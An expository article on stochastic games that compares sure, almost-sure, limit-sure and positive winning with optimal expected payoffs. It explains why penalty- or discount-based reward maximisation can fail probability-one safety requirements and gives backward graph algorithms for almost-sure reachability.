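# Probability-one guarantees and optimal expected payoffs in stochastic games

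## Stochastic games and the ways of defining success

A stochastic game is a mathematical model of a system that moves from state to state. Each step depends on chance and on the choices of one or more players, as in backgammon. Computer scientists use stochastic games to model a program that runs in an environment it does not control. In reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns from rewards, researchers use them to model agents that act under uncertainty.

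Stochastic games raise the qualitative question of whether a player can win with probability one, and the quantitative question of how high the player can make the probability of winning or the expected payoff.

The quantitative question came first. Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) defined the model and proved that it has an equilibrium in which each player's choice depends only on the current state. Solan and Vieille's retrospective, *Stochastic games* (2015), calls it the first general model of a game that develops over time. Shapley assumed that play ends with probability 1. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* dropped that assumption, and Mertens and Neyman's *Stochastic games have a value* (1982) proved that endless games with finitely many states and moves have a value even when later rewards count as much as early ones. Anne Condon brought the subject into complexity theory with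 *The complexity of stochastic games* (1992). Her simple stochastic games have vertices for a maximising player, a minimising player and chance, plus two sinks where play ends. She showed that deciding which player has the better chance of winning is in both NP and co-NP, so yes and no answers both have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. Soleymani and Farina's *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions* (2026) gave the first algorithm that runs in quasi-polynomial time (slightly more than polynomial, far less than exponential). Researchers had studied qualitative questions, about what happens with probability 1, for one-player systems since the 1980s. *Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 1998) considered games with simultaneous moves and distinguished three degrees of certainty with which a player can reach a target. *Concurrent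 Omega-Regular Games* (de Alfaro and Henzinger, 2000) added weaker guarantees and a much larger class of goals.

### States, moves and strategies

A finite stochastic game has a finite set of states and, at each state, a finite set of moves for player 1 and another for player 2. A state together with a pair of moves fixes a probability distribution over the next state. Both players pick a move, chance picks the next state from that distribution, and the same thing happens again, forever. The infinite sequence of states that results is a play. (Games that stop fit the scheme too: their final states just loop back to themselves.)

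A strategy is a rule that takes the history so far and returns a probability distribution over the player's available moves. It is deterministic if it always puts all the probability on one move, and positional if it depends only on the current state. We write $\sigma$ for a strategy of player 1 and $\tau$ for a strategy of player 2. Once $\sigma$, $\tau$ and a starting state $s$ are fixed, the game is a random process. The probability of any finite opening of a play is the product of the probabilities of its steps. These products determine the probability $\Pr_s^{\sigma,\tau}(W)$ that the infinite play is in $W$, for every set $W$ that comes up in practice.

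Three cases of the model matter most. If player 2 never has more than one move, only player 1 and chance remain, and the game is a Markov decision process (MDP), sometimes called a 1½-player game, with chance as the half player. In a turn-based game, both players have choices, but never at the same state, so whoever moves knows everything that has happened. In a concurrent game, both players may have several moves at the same state, and they choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. Rock-paper-scissors is a one-round concurrent game.

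Strategies are allowed to randomise because the players choose simultaneously. De Alfaro and colleagues illustrate this with a snowball fight. In each round player 1 throws at the left or the right window while player 2 stands behind one of the two. A hit ends the game, and a miss leads to another round. If player 1 uses a deterministic strategy, player 2 has a strategy that puts her behind the other window in every round, so she is never hit. But if player 1 tosses a fair coin before each throw to choose the window, each throw hits with probability 1/2 wherever she stands. Her chance of surviving $n$ rounds is $1/2^n$, so she is eventually hit with probability one. The rules of this game involve no chance, so all the randomness comes from the strategy. De Alfaro and Henzinger note that randomised strategies do not help players win turn-based games.

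### Objectives and payoffs

An objective is the set of infinite plays that count as a win for player 1. Player 2 wins all the others. For a delivery robot, "get to the loading dock at least once" is a reachability objective, and "never enter the stairwell" is a safety objective. "Keep coming back to the charger, infinitely often" is a Büchi objective, named after the logician Julius Richard Büchi. A reachability win or a safety loss happens at a definite step, but no finite stretch of play settles a Büchi objective.

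Parity objectives include reachability, safety and Büchi objectives as special cases. Each state has a whole number, its priority, and player 1 wins if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. Some papers use the largest instead, and it is easy to convert between the two. In a Büchi objective, the target states have priority 0 and all other states have priority 1. Reachability uses the same priorities, but play stays at the target once it arrives. For safety, bad states have priority 1 and all other states have priority 0, and play stays at a bad state once it arrives. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) explains that any specification in linear temporal logic, a standard language for requirements such as "every request eventually gets an answer", can be turned into a parity objective on a suitably enlarged game.

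Wins and losses are sometimes too coarse, and then each step carries a reward. Let $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ be the rewards along a play. A payoff function turns this sequence into one number, and the usual choices are:

- the discounted payoff $\sum_i \lambda^i r_i$, with a discount factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1;
- the total payoff, which is the limit of the running sums $r_0 + \dots + r_{n-1}$;
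- the long-run average, also known as the mean payoff, which is the limit of $\frac{1}{n}(r_0 + \dots + r_{n-1})$.

The running sums and averages may oscillate without converging, so careful definitions use an upper or a lower limit. The textbook *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023) uses the upper limit for totals, so the rewards 1, −1, 1, −1, … have total payoff 1 and the rewards −1, 1, −1, 1, … have total payoff 0, though both have a long-run average of 0.

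Which of two plays is better can depend on the choice of payoff. Suppose the first play gives a reward of 1 at the first step and nothing afterwards, while the second gives nothing for 1,000 steps and then 1 at every step forever. With discount factor $\lambda = 0.99$, the first play has the higher discounted payoff (1 versus about 0.004), but the second has the higher long-run average (1 versus 0).

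The probability of winning is the expected payoff when a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. Conversely, Bertrand and colleagues give a construction that turns a discounted game into a reachability game. It scales the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and ends the game after each step with probability $1-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the discount factor, so a discount factor of 0.99 gives a 1% chance of stopping at each step. If the game ends at a step with reward $r$, play moves to the target with probability $r$ and to a losing sink otherwise. The probability of reaching the target then equals $(1-\lambda)$ times the expected discounted payoff.

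### Four ways to win, and the value

Given an objective $W$ for player 1 and a starting state $s$, "player 1 can win from $s$" has at least four precise meanings.

| Winning mode | Condition | What player 1 gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sure | $\exists\sigma\ \forall\tau$: every play from $s$ consistent with $\sigma$ and $\tau$ is in $W$ | A win however the chance events turn out |
| Almost-sure | $\exists\sigma\ \forall\tau:\ \Pr_s^{\sigma,\tau}(W)=1$ | One strategy whose losing plays, if there are any, have probability 0 in total |
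| Limit-sure | $\forall\varepsilon>0\ \exists\sigma\ \forall\tau:\ \Pr_s^{\sigma,\tau}(W)\ge 1-\varepsilon$ | For any failure rate above 0, a strategy that stays within it |
| Positive | $\exists\sigma\ \forall\tau:\ \Pr_s^{\sigma,\tau}(W)>0$ | Some chance of winning, with no promise about its size |

The set of states from which player 1 wins in a given mode is the winning region for that mode. The quantitative counterpart is the value,

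$$\mathrm{val}(s)=\sup_{\sigma}\,\inf_{\tau}\,\Pr\nolimits_s^{\sigma,\tau}(W),$$

or the same expression with the expected payoff in place of the probability. For each $\sigma$, take the worst that player 2 can do to it (the infimum), and then see how high player 1 can push that worst case (the supremum). Player 1 can guarantee any number below the value. Whether some strategy guarantees the value itself is a separate matter, which is why the formula has a supremum and not a maximum. Bertrand and colleagues credit Maitra and Sudderth with the theorem that, for bounded payoffs, player 2's version of the calculation (an infimum over $\tau$ of a supremum over $\sigma$) gives the same number.

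In all of these definitions $\sigma$ comes before $\tau$, so player 1 must commit to a strategy that works against every opponent, including one who knows it in advance. The reverse order would let player 1 see $\tau$ before choosing $\sigma$. In the snowball fight with only deterministic strategies, this would change the answer, because a thrower who knows where player 2 will stand hits her in the first round.

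A player wins almost surely if a single strategy wins with probability 1, and limit-surely if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, some strategy wins with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. The limit-sure strategy may depend on $\varepsilon$, so a player may need one strategy for a failure rate of one in a thousand and a different one for one in a million, and have none that reduces the failure rate to zero. Limit-sure winning means having value 1, so a value of 1 does not guarantee that a probability-one strategy exists, and in some concurrent games none does.

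A single coin, with no players, is enough to show the difference between sure and almost-sure winning. Suppose we toss a fair coin until it lands heads, which is the target. The probability of $n$ tails in a row is $1/2^n$, which goes to 0 as $n$ grows, so the coin eventually lands heads with probability 1. But an infinite sequence of tails is also a possible play, and it never reaches the target, so the game is won almost surely but not surely. That one sequence doesn't matter in most applications. The time needed to reach the target matters more in practice. A coin that lands heads with probability 1/1000 also lands heads eventually with probability 1, but this takes 1,000 tosses on average, and no fixed number of tosses is certain to be enough.

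De Alfaro and colleagues work out how long reachability can take in each mode. From a surely winning state, player 1 can reach the target within a number of rounds no larger than the number of states. From a state that is almost-surely but not surely winning, there is no such deadline, but player 1 can keep the expected number of rounds below a fixed bound. From a state that is limit-surely but not almost-surely winning, player 1 cannot guarantee even a bound on the expected number of rounds.

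Each mode in the table implies the ones below it. In a turn-based game without chance, the sure, almost-sure and limit-sure regions are identical for any of the objectives above. In turn-based games with chance, sure winning can differ from the other two, as the coin example shows, but almost-sure and limit-sure winning still coincide. Those two can differ only when players move simultaneously.

Safety objectives are a special case because sure, almost-sure and limit-sure winning coincide for them, even in concurrent games. This is because a safety loss happens at a definite step. Suppose player 1 cannot win surely from $s$. Then whatever player 1 does, some sequence of replies and chance events leads to a bad state within a bounded number of steps. Player 2 does not need to know which replies those are. If she picks all her moves uniformly at random, she will play the damaging ones with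 at least some fixed positive probability, which keeps player 1's chance of staying safe below 1 by a fixed margin.

De Alfaro and Henzinger prove that player 1 wins almost surely from a state exactly when player 2 has no strategy that gives her a positive chance of the opposite outcome. Player 1 wins limit-surely exactly when player 2 cannot keep her chance above any fixed positive number. It follows that positive winning and having a value above 0 are the same in turn-based games. They can differ in concurrent games, because a strategy may win with positive probability against each opposing strategy while those probabilities get arbitrarily close to 0.

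### A five-state game

In the following turn-based game, player 1 has the reachability objective of getting to Goal. Player 1 moves at A and B, and player 2 moves at C. Goal and Trap are final.

| State | Who moves | Available moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Player 1 | *Toss*: Goal with probability 0.5, otherwise stay at A. *Pass*: go to B |
| B | Player 1 | *Gamble*: Goal with probability 0.9, Trap with probability 0.1. *Defer*: go to C |
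| C | Player 2 | *Return*: go to B. *Strike*: Goal with probability 0.2, Trap with probability 0.8 |

At A, player 1 can keep tossing until Goal comes up. As in the coin example, A is therefore almost-surely winning and has value 1. It is not surely winning, because every toss could fail and passing to B only adds the risk of Trap.

At B, gambling wins with probability 0.9. Deferring lets player 2 choose, and player 2 can strike, which leaves player 1 with a 0.2 probability of winning. The value of B is therefore 0.9. A single strategy of player 2, always striking at C, is enough to prevent player 1 from winning almost surely from B. Against that strategy, player 1 ends up in Trap with probability at least 0.1, whichever action player 1 chooses at B.

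At C, player 1 would get 0.2 if player 2 strikes and 0.9 if play returns to B, so player 2 strikes and the value at C is 0.2. Player 1 still wins positively from C, because gambling at B gives player 1 a chance of at least 0.2 against every strategy of player 2.

| State | Sure | Almost-sure | Positive | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| A | no | yes | yes | 1 |
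| B | no | no | yes | 0.9 |
| C | no | no | yes | 0.2 |
| Trap | no | no | no | 0 |

B and C have the same entries in every qualitative column. The difference between 0.9 and 0.2 would matter a great deal to someone choosing where to start, but none of the winning modes reflects it. Even if the gamble at B succeeded with probability 0.999999 instead of 0.9, B would still be positively but not almost-surely winning. Its classification would change only if Trap were removed from the gamble's support, the set of outcomes with probability above 0.

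The value column also doesn't show how long it takes to reach Goal. If the fair toss at A were replaced by one that succeeds with probability one in a million, A would still be almost-sure and have value 1, but the average wait under the tossing strategy would grow from two steps to a million. A discounted payoff reflects this delay. If reaching Goal gives a payoff of 1, discounted by a factor of 0.99 for each step, then tossing until Goal is reached is worth about 0.98 with the fair coin and about 0.0001 with the one-in-a-million coin.

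## Why the strategy with the highest expected payoff can fail a probability-one requirement

If the payoff is the probability of winning and some strategy wins with probability one, then every strategy that maximises the payoff also wins with probability one. Maximising expected payoff can conflict with the probability-one requirement when the payoff also counts something else, such as money or speed, because the agent will accept some chance of losing in exchange for a large enough gain. This can happen even with one player and two actions.

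### Penalties for crashing

Suppose a delivery robot can take a safe route with a payoff of 10, or a risky route that has a payoff of 100 with probability 0.99 and otherwise ends in a crash. If a crash has a payoff of 0, the risky route's expected payoff is 99, so a robot that maximises expected payoff takes it. Subtracting a penalty $C$ for crashing can make the robot prefer the safe route, but only if $C$ exceeds 8,900, because the risky route's expected payoff is then $99 - 0.01C$.

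That threshold depends on how likely the crash is. With crash probability $p$, the maximiser prefers the safe route when

$$C > \frac{90}{p} - 100,$$

so at $p = 0.0001$ the penalty has to exceed 899,900. Even a penalty of one million deters only risks above about 1 in 11,000. Since $90/p$ grows without limit as $p$ shrinks, no finite penalty works in every model. The probability-one requirement rules out the risky route for every $p$ above 0.

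In one fixed finite model that has a safe strategy, though, a large enough penalty $C$ works. A finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic positional strategies, and one of them is always optimal. Among those that can crash, let $p_{\min} > 0$ be the smallest crash probability and $M$ the highest expected payoff before penalties. Let $m$ be the expected payoff of some safe strategy. With the penalty, each strategy that can crash has an expected payoff of at most $M - p_{\min}C$, which is less than $m$ once $C$ exceeds $(M-m)/p_{\min}$. For the robot this is $(99-10)/0.01$, or 8,900 again. The argument fails for an infinite family of models, because the crash probabilities can get arbitrarily close to 0.

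Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) prove a more general result in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*. They study planning problems in which an agent incurs costs on the way to a goal and may enter a dead end, a state from which it can no longer reach the goal. If the penalty for a dead end is above a finite threshold that depends on the problem, the strategies with the lowest expected cost, including the penalty, are exactly those that first maximise the probability of reaching the goal and then minimise the expected cost of the runs that reach it. This holds even if no strategy reaches the goal with probability 1.

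If the penalty for reaching a dead end is too small, minimising expected cost doesn't guarantee reaching the goal. For example, one action might cost 1 and lead to the goal or to a dead end with equal probability, while another costs 3 and always leads to the goal. With a penalty of 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so a cost minimiser may choose the first action, which fails half the time.

Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the penalty, but they found it easy to guess. A value of 500 gave the right strategy on all 21 of their benchmark problems. Solving the problems with a penalty was at least ten times faster than maximising the goal probability first and minimising cost second.

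Guessing a large enough penalty is harder when the rewards are badly designed. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When they rewarded it only for reaching its target orbit, any positive penalty kept it safe. When they gave it a reward of 1 for every step spent near the target altitude, whatever its speed, they needed a penalty of 111, because a satellite moving too fast to be saved could still collect rewards before it failed.

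### Discounting and the wait for success

Discounting can cause the same conflict without any crash penalty. Suppose an agent can retry a task that succeeds with probability 0.1 at each step, and a failed attempt does no harm. It can also take a gamble that succeeds at once with probability 0.6 and otherwise fails forever. Success pays 1 and nothing else pays anything. Retrying succeeds with probability 1, but with discount factor $\lambda$ it is worth

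$$\sum_{k\ge 1} \lambda^k \cdot 0.1 \cdot 0.9^{k-1} = \frac{0.1\lambda}{1-0.9\lambda},$$

while the gamble is worth $0.6\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.9$ these come to about 0.474 and 0.54, so the maximiser gambles and accepts a 40% chance of permanent failure. The preference flips at $\lambda = 25/27$, or about 0.926.

The maximiser chooses the wrong strategy here because a discount factor of 0.9 treats the process as if it had a 10% chance of stopping at each step, and the real process doesn't stop. If it did have that chance of stopping, gambling would be the better way to succeed.

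As with penalties, no single discount factor below 1 works in every model. If each retry succeeds with probability 0.01, the preferred strategy changes at a discount factor of about 0.9933, and with probability 0.001 it changes at about 0.9993. In a fixed finite model, a factor close enough to 1 works. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the discounted payoff of each of the finitely many deterministic positional strategies approaches that strategy's probability of success, so the strategies that succeed with probability 1 eventually have higher payoffs than the others.

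Discounting also weakens penalties, because a crash often comes some time after the mistake that made it unavoidable. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculate how large the penalty must then be in a system without chance. Rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, failure follows within $H$ steps once it is unavoidable, and the agent pays $C$ at every step after failing. Every safe action is then better than every unsafe one if

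$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\lambda^{H}} - r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\lambda = 0.99$, the threshold is about 0.11 for $H = 10$ and about 23,000 for $H = 1{,}000$. Massiani and colleagues find the same exponential growth and warn that a short-sighted agent may need an extremely large penalty.

The same calculation works for systems with chance, provided that safe actions carry no risk and every other action leads to failure within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$, whatever the agent does next. The denominator becomes $q\lambda^H$, so the penalty must be larger when failures are rarer or take longer to occur. Thomas and colleagues sketch a version for systems with chance in which the permitted actions may carry a risk of up to $p$. Their threshold has $q\lambda^H - p$ in the denominator. By their definitions, $q$ cannot exceed $p$, so this difference is never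 positive and the formula gives no usable penalty.

Their experiments used four simulated robots that had to avoid falling or hitting their heads. The penalty method led to far fewer safety violations than the methods that learned without a model of the system. Raising $C$ reduced the violations further but slowed learning.

### A small risk taken again and again

Suppose a machine can run slowly, earning 1 per step without risk, or fast, earning 2 per step with a probability of 0.001 of breaking for good at each step. With a discount factor of 0.99, running slowly forever has an expected payoff of 100 and running fast forever has one of about 182, so running fast maximises the expected payoff. But the probability that the machine still works after 1,000 fast steps is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, and this probability approaches 0 as the number of steps grows. The strategy with the highest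 expected payoff eventually breaks the machine with probability 1, even though running slowly would never break it.

A penalty of just over 910 for breaking the machine would lead the maximiser to run it slowly. So would using the long-run average reward as the payoff. That average is 1 for running slowly and 0 for running fast, since a broken machine earns nothing. But if the owner could rent out the broken machine for 1.5 per step, the long-run average would also favour breaking it.

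The example also shows why a limit on the risk per step is a weak safety requirement. To keep the total risk over 1,000 steps below 1%, the risk per step must be no more than about 0.00001, and over an unlimited time any constant positive risk leads to failure with probability 1. An agent has a positive chance of surviving forever only if the risks shrink quickly enough. For example, if the successive risks are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it survives forever with probability 1/2.

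### The continuity axiom and lexicographic utility

Adjusting the penalty or the discount factor can reproduce the probability-one requirement in one model, but not in all of them at once. The reason lies in the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They considered preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, and imposed four axioms:

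- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $B$ at least as good as $C$, then $A$ is at least as good as $C$.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them is better.
- Continuity: if $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $B$ at least as good as $C$, then some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.

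Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some real-valued utility function. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) shows how to construct the utilities using the continuity axiom. The best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. The utility of any other outcome is the probability $p$ at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise.

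The robot puts safety with probability one before payoff, and it ranks a payoff of 100 above 10, and 10 above a crash. It prefers 10 to any mixture of 100 and a crash in which the crash has positive probability, but it prefers 100 to 10 when the crash has probability zero. So there is no probability $p$ of receiving 100 at which the robot is indifferent between the mixture and 10. This violates continuity, so the expected value of a real-valued utility function cannot represent the robot's preference.

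The same limit applies to rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) adds a fifth axiom, about how preferences treat delay, and gives an algorithm that constructs a reward function from any preference satisfying all five. Continuity is one of the five, so the algorithm does not cover preferences that violate it.

An agent with a probability-one requirement can violate independence as well as continuity. Suppose the agent treats the requirement as a yes-or-no test and compares strategies by expected payoff when they all fail it. Before the robot sets out, a fair coin toss determines whether it crashes immediately, whichever route was planned. Both plans now fail the test, so the agent plans to take the risky route, which is worth 49.5 against 5 for the safe one. If the robot survives the coin toss, the safe route passes the test again and the agent switches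 to it. The coin toss gives both routes the same chance of an immediate crash but still reverses the agent's preference, which violates independence.

Using the probability of safety instead of the yes-or-no test restores independence. Melvin Hausner showed in *Multidimensional Utilities* (1954) that preferences satisfying every axiom except continuity still have an expected utility, but its values are vectors. The agent compares two vectors lexicographically, by the first entry in which they differ.

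Hausner's theorem doesn't specify how many entries the vectors need, but *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies a case where two are enough. Under its "Safety First" axiom, one outcome is so bad that any lottery giving it positive probability is worse than every safe lottery. The paper assumes continuity only for safe lotteries and keeps the other three axioms for all lotteries. Every safe outcome then has utility $(0, u)$, where $u$ is an ordinary utility, and the unsafe outcome has utility $(-1, 0)$. The first entry of a lottery's expected utility is minus the probability of the unsafe outcome. The second is the expected payoff, with the unsafe outcome counting as 0.

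Here is how different criteria evaluate the safe route and two risky ones. The penalty for a crash is 10,000, which is enough to make a risky route worse than the safe one if its crash probability is 0.01, but not if it is 0.0001.

| Route | Expected payoff, no penalty | With penalty of 10,000 | Passes the yes-or-no test | Lexicographic utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 10 | 10 | yes | (0, 10) |
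| Crash probability 0.0001 | 99.99 | 98.99 | no | (−0.0001, 99.99) |
| Crash probability 0.01 | 99 | −1 | no | (−0.01, 99) |

The lexicographic order puts the safe route first and also ranks the two risky routes by how safe they are.

Shakerinava and colleagues extend the result to sequences of events by assuming that past events don't affect preferences about the future. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the two entries of the utility. If an event $e$ with reward $r(e)$ comes first and a random continuation $\tau$ follows, then with a constant discount factor

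$$u_2(e\tau) = \bigl(1+u_1(\tau)\bigr)\,r(e) + \lambda\,u_2(\tau).$$

The factor $1+u_1(\tau)$ is the probability that the continuation is safe, so rewards earned before a crash add nothing to the payoff. This would have removed the satellite's incentive to collect rewards before failing.

They also prove that finite MDPs with lexicographic rewards have a deterministic positional strategy that is optimal from every starting state. The theorem assumes that every entry of the utility has a discount factor below 1. The safety entry in their model has a factor of 1, because a late crash is as bad as an early one, so the theorem doesn't directly cover that model. Discounting the safety entry slightly would satisfy the assumption, and strategies with no risk of crashing would still be the only ones with a discounted risk of 0. But among strategies that can crash, the agent might prefer one with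 a higher chance of crashing if the crash came late enough.

### Objections and replies

The probability-one criterion is a yes-or-no test, so it cannot rank two strategies that both succeed with probability below 1. A strategy with a one-in-a-billion chance of crashing and another that crashes half the time both fail. If every action in a model has some chance of ending in a crash, every strategy fails and the test gives no guidance. Massiani and colleagues accept this for their own definition of safety. When no strategy can avoid failure for certain, they recommend bounding the risk instead, and they expect that penalising failure would make the agent's choices worse.

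One reply is that a preference may leave some pairs unranked. *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017) shows that preferences satisfying a strong form of independence can have a vector-valued representation even without completeness or continuity. This makes incomplete preferences more defensible, but an agent facing two imperfect strategies still has to pick one.

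Lexicographic utility is more useful because it picks the strategy with the higher probability of safety. The two-stage criterion of Kolobov and colleagues does the same. They illustrate it with an ascent of Mount Everest in which every plan carries some risk of death. If death has an infinite cost, every plan has an infinite expected cost, so expected cost cannot be used to rank the plans. Their criterion instead selects the plan most likely to reach the summit and uses cost only to break ties.

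Another option is to require a probability below 1. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) lets the designer choose the required probability of reaching a goal while avoiding bad states. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an agent to minimise cost while keeping its probability of doing both at or above a minimum.

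Shakerinava and colleagues point out that maximising payoff under a threshold constraint like this may require random choices, and that the best positional strategy may depend on where play starts. They also point out that the resulting preferences violate independence as well as continuity.

Penalties are also a poor way to enforce a risk threshold. In an example by Massiani and colleagues, an agent can stay safe or take a rewarding action that leads to failure, and the risk limit allows it to take the rewarding action up to 10% of the time. An agent that maximises expected payoff always takes this action if the penalty for failure is below 10, and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, it is indifferent between all frequencies, so it has no reason to choose 10%. Penalties can enforce a limit of zero risk more easily, because any sufficiently large penalty works.

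The most serious objection to the probability-one criterion is that it rules out any trade of safety for payoff, however good. The robot would reject a route with a payoff of a billion if it had a one-in-a-trillion chance of crashing. Ranking strategies by their probability of safety makes this worse. If the safest available route has a crash probability of 0.1, a lexicographic agent will not accept 0.1000001 for any payoff. It considers payoff only when two strategies have exactly the same probability of safety, which may almost never happen when every action affects safety slightly.

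The forum essay *VNM expected utility theory* accepts this consequence. It takes a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility to represent only the strongest preferences in a given context. Indifference then means "not caring enough to sacrifice likelihoods of important things", and weaker preferences only break ties.

A compromise that allows some slack in the crash probability can make an agent's preferences cyclic. Suppose an agent chooses the route with the higher payoff when two crash probabilities are within 0.001 of each other, and the safer route otherwise. Three routes have crash probabilities of 0, 0.0008 and 0.0016 and pay 10, 20 and 30. The agent prefers the second to the first and the third to the second, but also the first to the third. Measuring the slack from the safest available route avoids the cycle, but this is again a risk limit, with the drawbacks already described.

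A better reply is to restrict the criterion to outcomes that should never be traded for a higher payoff. Kolobov and colleagues contrast climbing Everest with travelling to a concert in another city. A business jet would almost certainly arrive in time, while a much cheaper airline connection might not. Missing the concert wastes no more than the price of the ticket, so a sensible traveller risks the connection, and a finite penalty is correct. Everest is a less convincing example of an infinite penalty, because someone who put survival above everything else would stay at home. Shakerinava and colleagues also limit lexicographic objectives to cases where trade-offs are inappropriate, and say that such cases may be less common in practice.

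The probability-one criterion also puts no limit on how long success may take. Retrying with a 0.1 chance of success per step eventually succeeds with probability 1, but it succeeds only about 57% of the time within eight steps. An immediate gamble succeeds 60% of the time. With eight steps available, the best strategy is to retry seven times and gamble on the last step, which succeeds about 81% of the time. Neither the criterion nor discounted payoff selects this strategy.

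If time is only a secondary concern, the agent can minimise the expected time among the strategies that succeed with probability 1. But it will then wait a million steps for success with probability 1 rather than accept a 0.999999 chance of succeeding immediately. A firm deadline has to be part of the objective, and then there may be no strategy that succeeds with probability 1. Here every strategy has some chance of missing the eight-step deadline.

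Despite these drawbacks, the probability-one criterion requires much less information than a penalty does. To set a penalty for the risky route, a designer must estimate the crash probability. If the estimate is 0.01 and the true value is 0.0001, the penalty may be a hundred times too small. To apply the probability-one criterion, the designer only needs to know whether a crash is possible.

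## Computing probability-one winning from the graph alone

In a finite turn-based game, whether player 1 can win with probability one depends on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. An algorithm can therefore work on a graph whose edges are the possible transitions. For reachability, safety and Büchi objectives, it can decide whether player 1 wins by searching this graph backward, which takes polynomial time. General parity objectives take longer but can also be solved without the probabilities.

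The algorithms are simpler if we represent randomness with separate chance states. Each move with a random outcome becomes an edge to a chance state, which has an edge to each possible outcome. The example below adds a starting state, D, to the earlier five-state game. From D, play goes to A or B with probability 1/2 each. Goal and Trap loop back to themselves.

| State | Who moves | Successors |
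| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Player 1 | Toss, B |
| B | Player 1 | Gamble, C |
| C | Player 2 | B, Strike |
| D | Chance | A, B |
| Toss | Chance | Goal, A |
| Gamble | Chance | Goal, Trap |
| Strike | Chance | Goal, Trap |

Let $n$ be the number of states, $m$ the number of edges and $p$ the smallest positive transition probability, which appears in the proofs but not in the algorithms. Every state has at least one successor.

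### Growing a set backwards from the target

For positive reachability, start with the set $Y$ of target states and keep adding states by three rules:

- A state of player 1 joins $Y$ when at least one of its successors is in $Y$.
- A state of player 2 joins when all its successors are in $Y$.
- A chance state joins when at least one of its successors is in $Y$.

In the example, $Y$ starts with only Goal. The algorithm first adds Toss, Gamble and Strike, then A and B, then C and D, but never Trap.

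Until play reaches the target, player 1 can move from a state in $Y$ to one that joined earlier, player 2 must do so, and chance does so with probability at least $p$. Play therefore reaches the target within $n$ steps with probability at least $p^n$. From a state outside $Y$, player 2 can keep play outside forever, because player 1 and chance have no edges into $Y$ and player 2 always has an edge that avoids it. So $Y$ is exactly the positive winning region.

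The search takes $O(m)$ time. For each state of player 2, the algorithm keeps a count of the successors that have not joined yet, so it looks at each edge only once.

For sure reachability, only one rule changes. A chance state joins $Y$ only when all its successors are in $Y$, so chance acts as a second opponent. In the example, nothing joins Goal, because even Toss can lead back to A. *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* (2026), which studies strategies that meet one parity objective surely and another almost surely, uses such sets and calls them sure attractors. It gives a running time for computing them that is quadratic in the number of states, which agrees with $O(m)$ because a graph on $n$ states can have up to $n^2$ edges.

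### Almost-sure reachability

Positive winning is too weak for a probability-one guarantee because a chance state in $Y$ may also lead to a state from which the player cannot guarantee a positive probability of reaching the target. The almost-sure algorithm keeps a set $X$ of states that it has not yet ruled out, and grows $Y$ inside it. The rules for the two players stay the same, but a chance state joins $Y$ only when all its successors are in $X$ and at least one is in $Y$. When $Y$ stops growing, the algorithm replaces $X$ with $Y$ and starts again from the target. It stops when a round removes no states from $X$.

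This is a nested fixed point. For each $X$, the inner loop finds the smallest set that contains the target and is closed under the rules. The outer loop finds the largest $X$ for which the inner loop returns $X$ itself.

| Round | $X$ at the start | Order in which states join $Y$ | States removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | All nine states | Goal; Toss, Gamble, Strike; A, B; C, D | Trap |
| 2 | All except Trap | Goal; Toss; A; D | B, C, Gamble, Strike |
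| 3 | Goal, Toss, A, D | Goal; Toss; A | D |
| 4 | Goal, Toss, A | Goal; Toss; A | None |

In round 2, Gamble and Strike cannot join $Y$ because both can lead to Trap. B can join only if Gamble or C does, and C can join only if both B and Strike do, so neither joins. D still joins because A is in $Y$ and B is still in $X$. By round 3, B is no longer in $X$, so the algorithm removes D as well. Only A and Goal remain of the original states, together with the chance state Toss.

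Player 1 wins almost surely from every state that remains by always moving to a successor that joined $Y$ earlier in the last round. Play never leaves $X$, and from every state in $X$ it reaches the target within $n$ steps with probability at least $p^n$. The probability of missing the target for $kn$ steps is therefore at most $(1-p^n)^k$, which goes to 0 as $k$ grows. This strategy is deterministic and positional.

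If the algorithm removes a state in round 1, player 2 can avoid the target with certainty from that state. If it removes the state in a later round, player 2 can always move to a state outside $Y$, and player 1 has no move into $Y$. Play can enter $Y$ only through a chance state that also has a successor outside $X$. At that chance state, play leaves $X$ with probability at least $p$ and reaches a state that the algorithm removed earlier, where the same argument applies. Player 2 can therefore make player 1 fail with probability at least $p^{k-1}$ from any state removed in round $k$.

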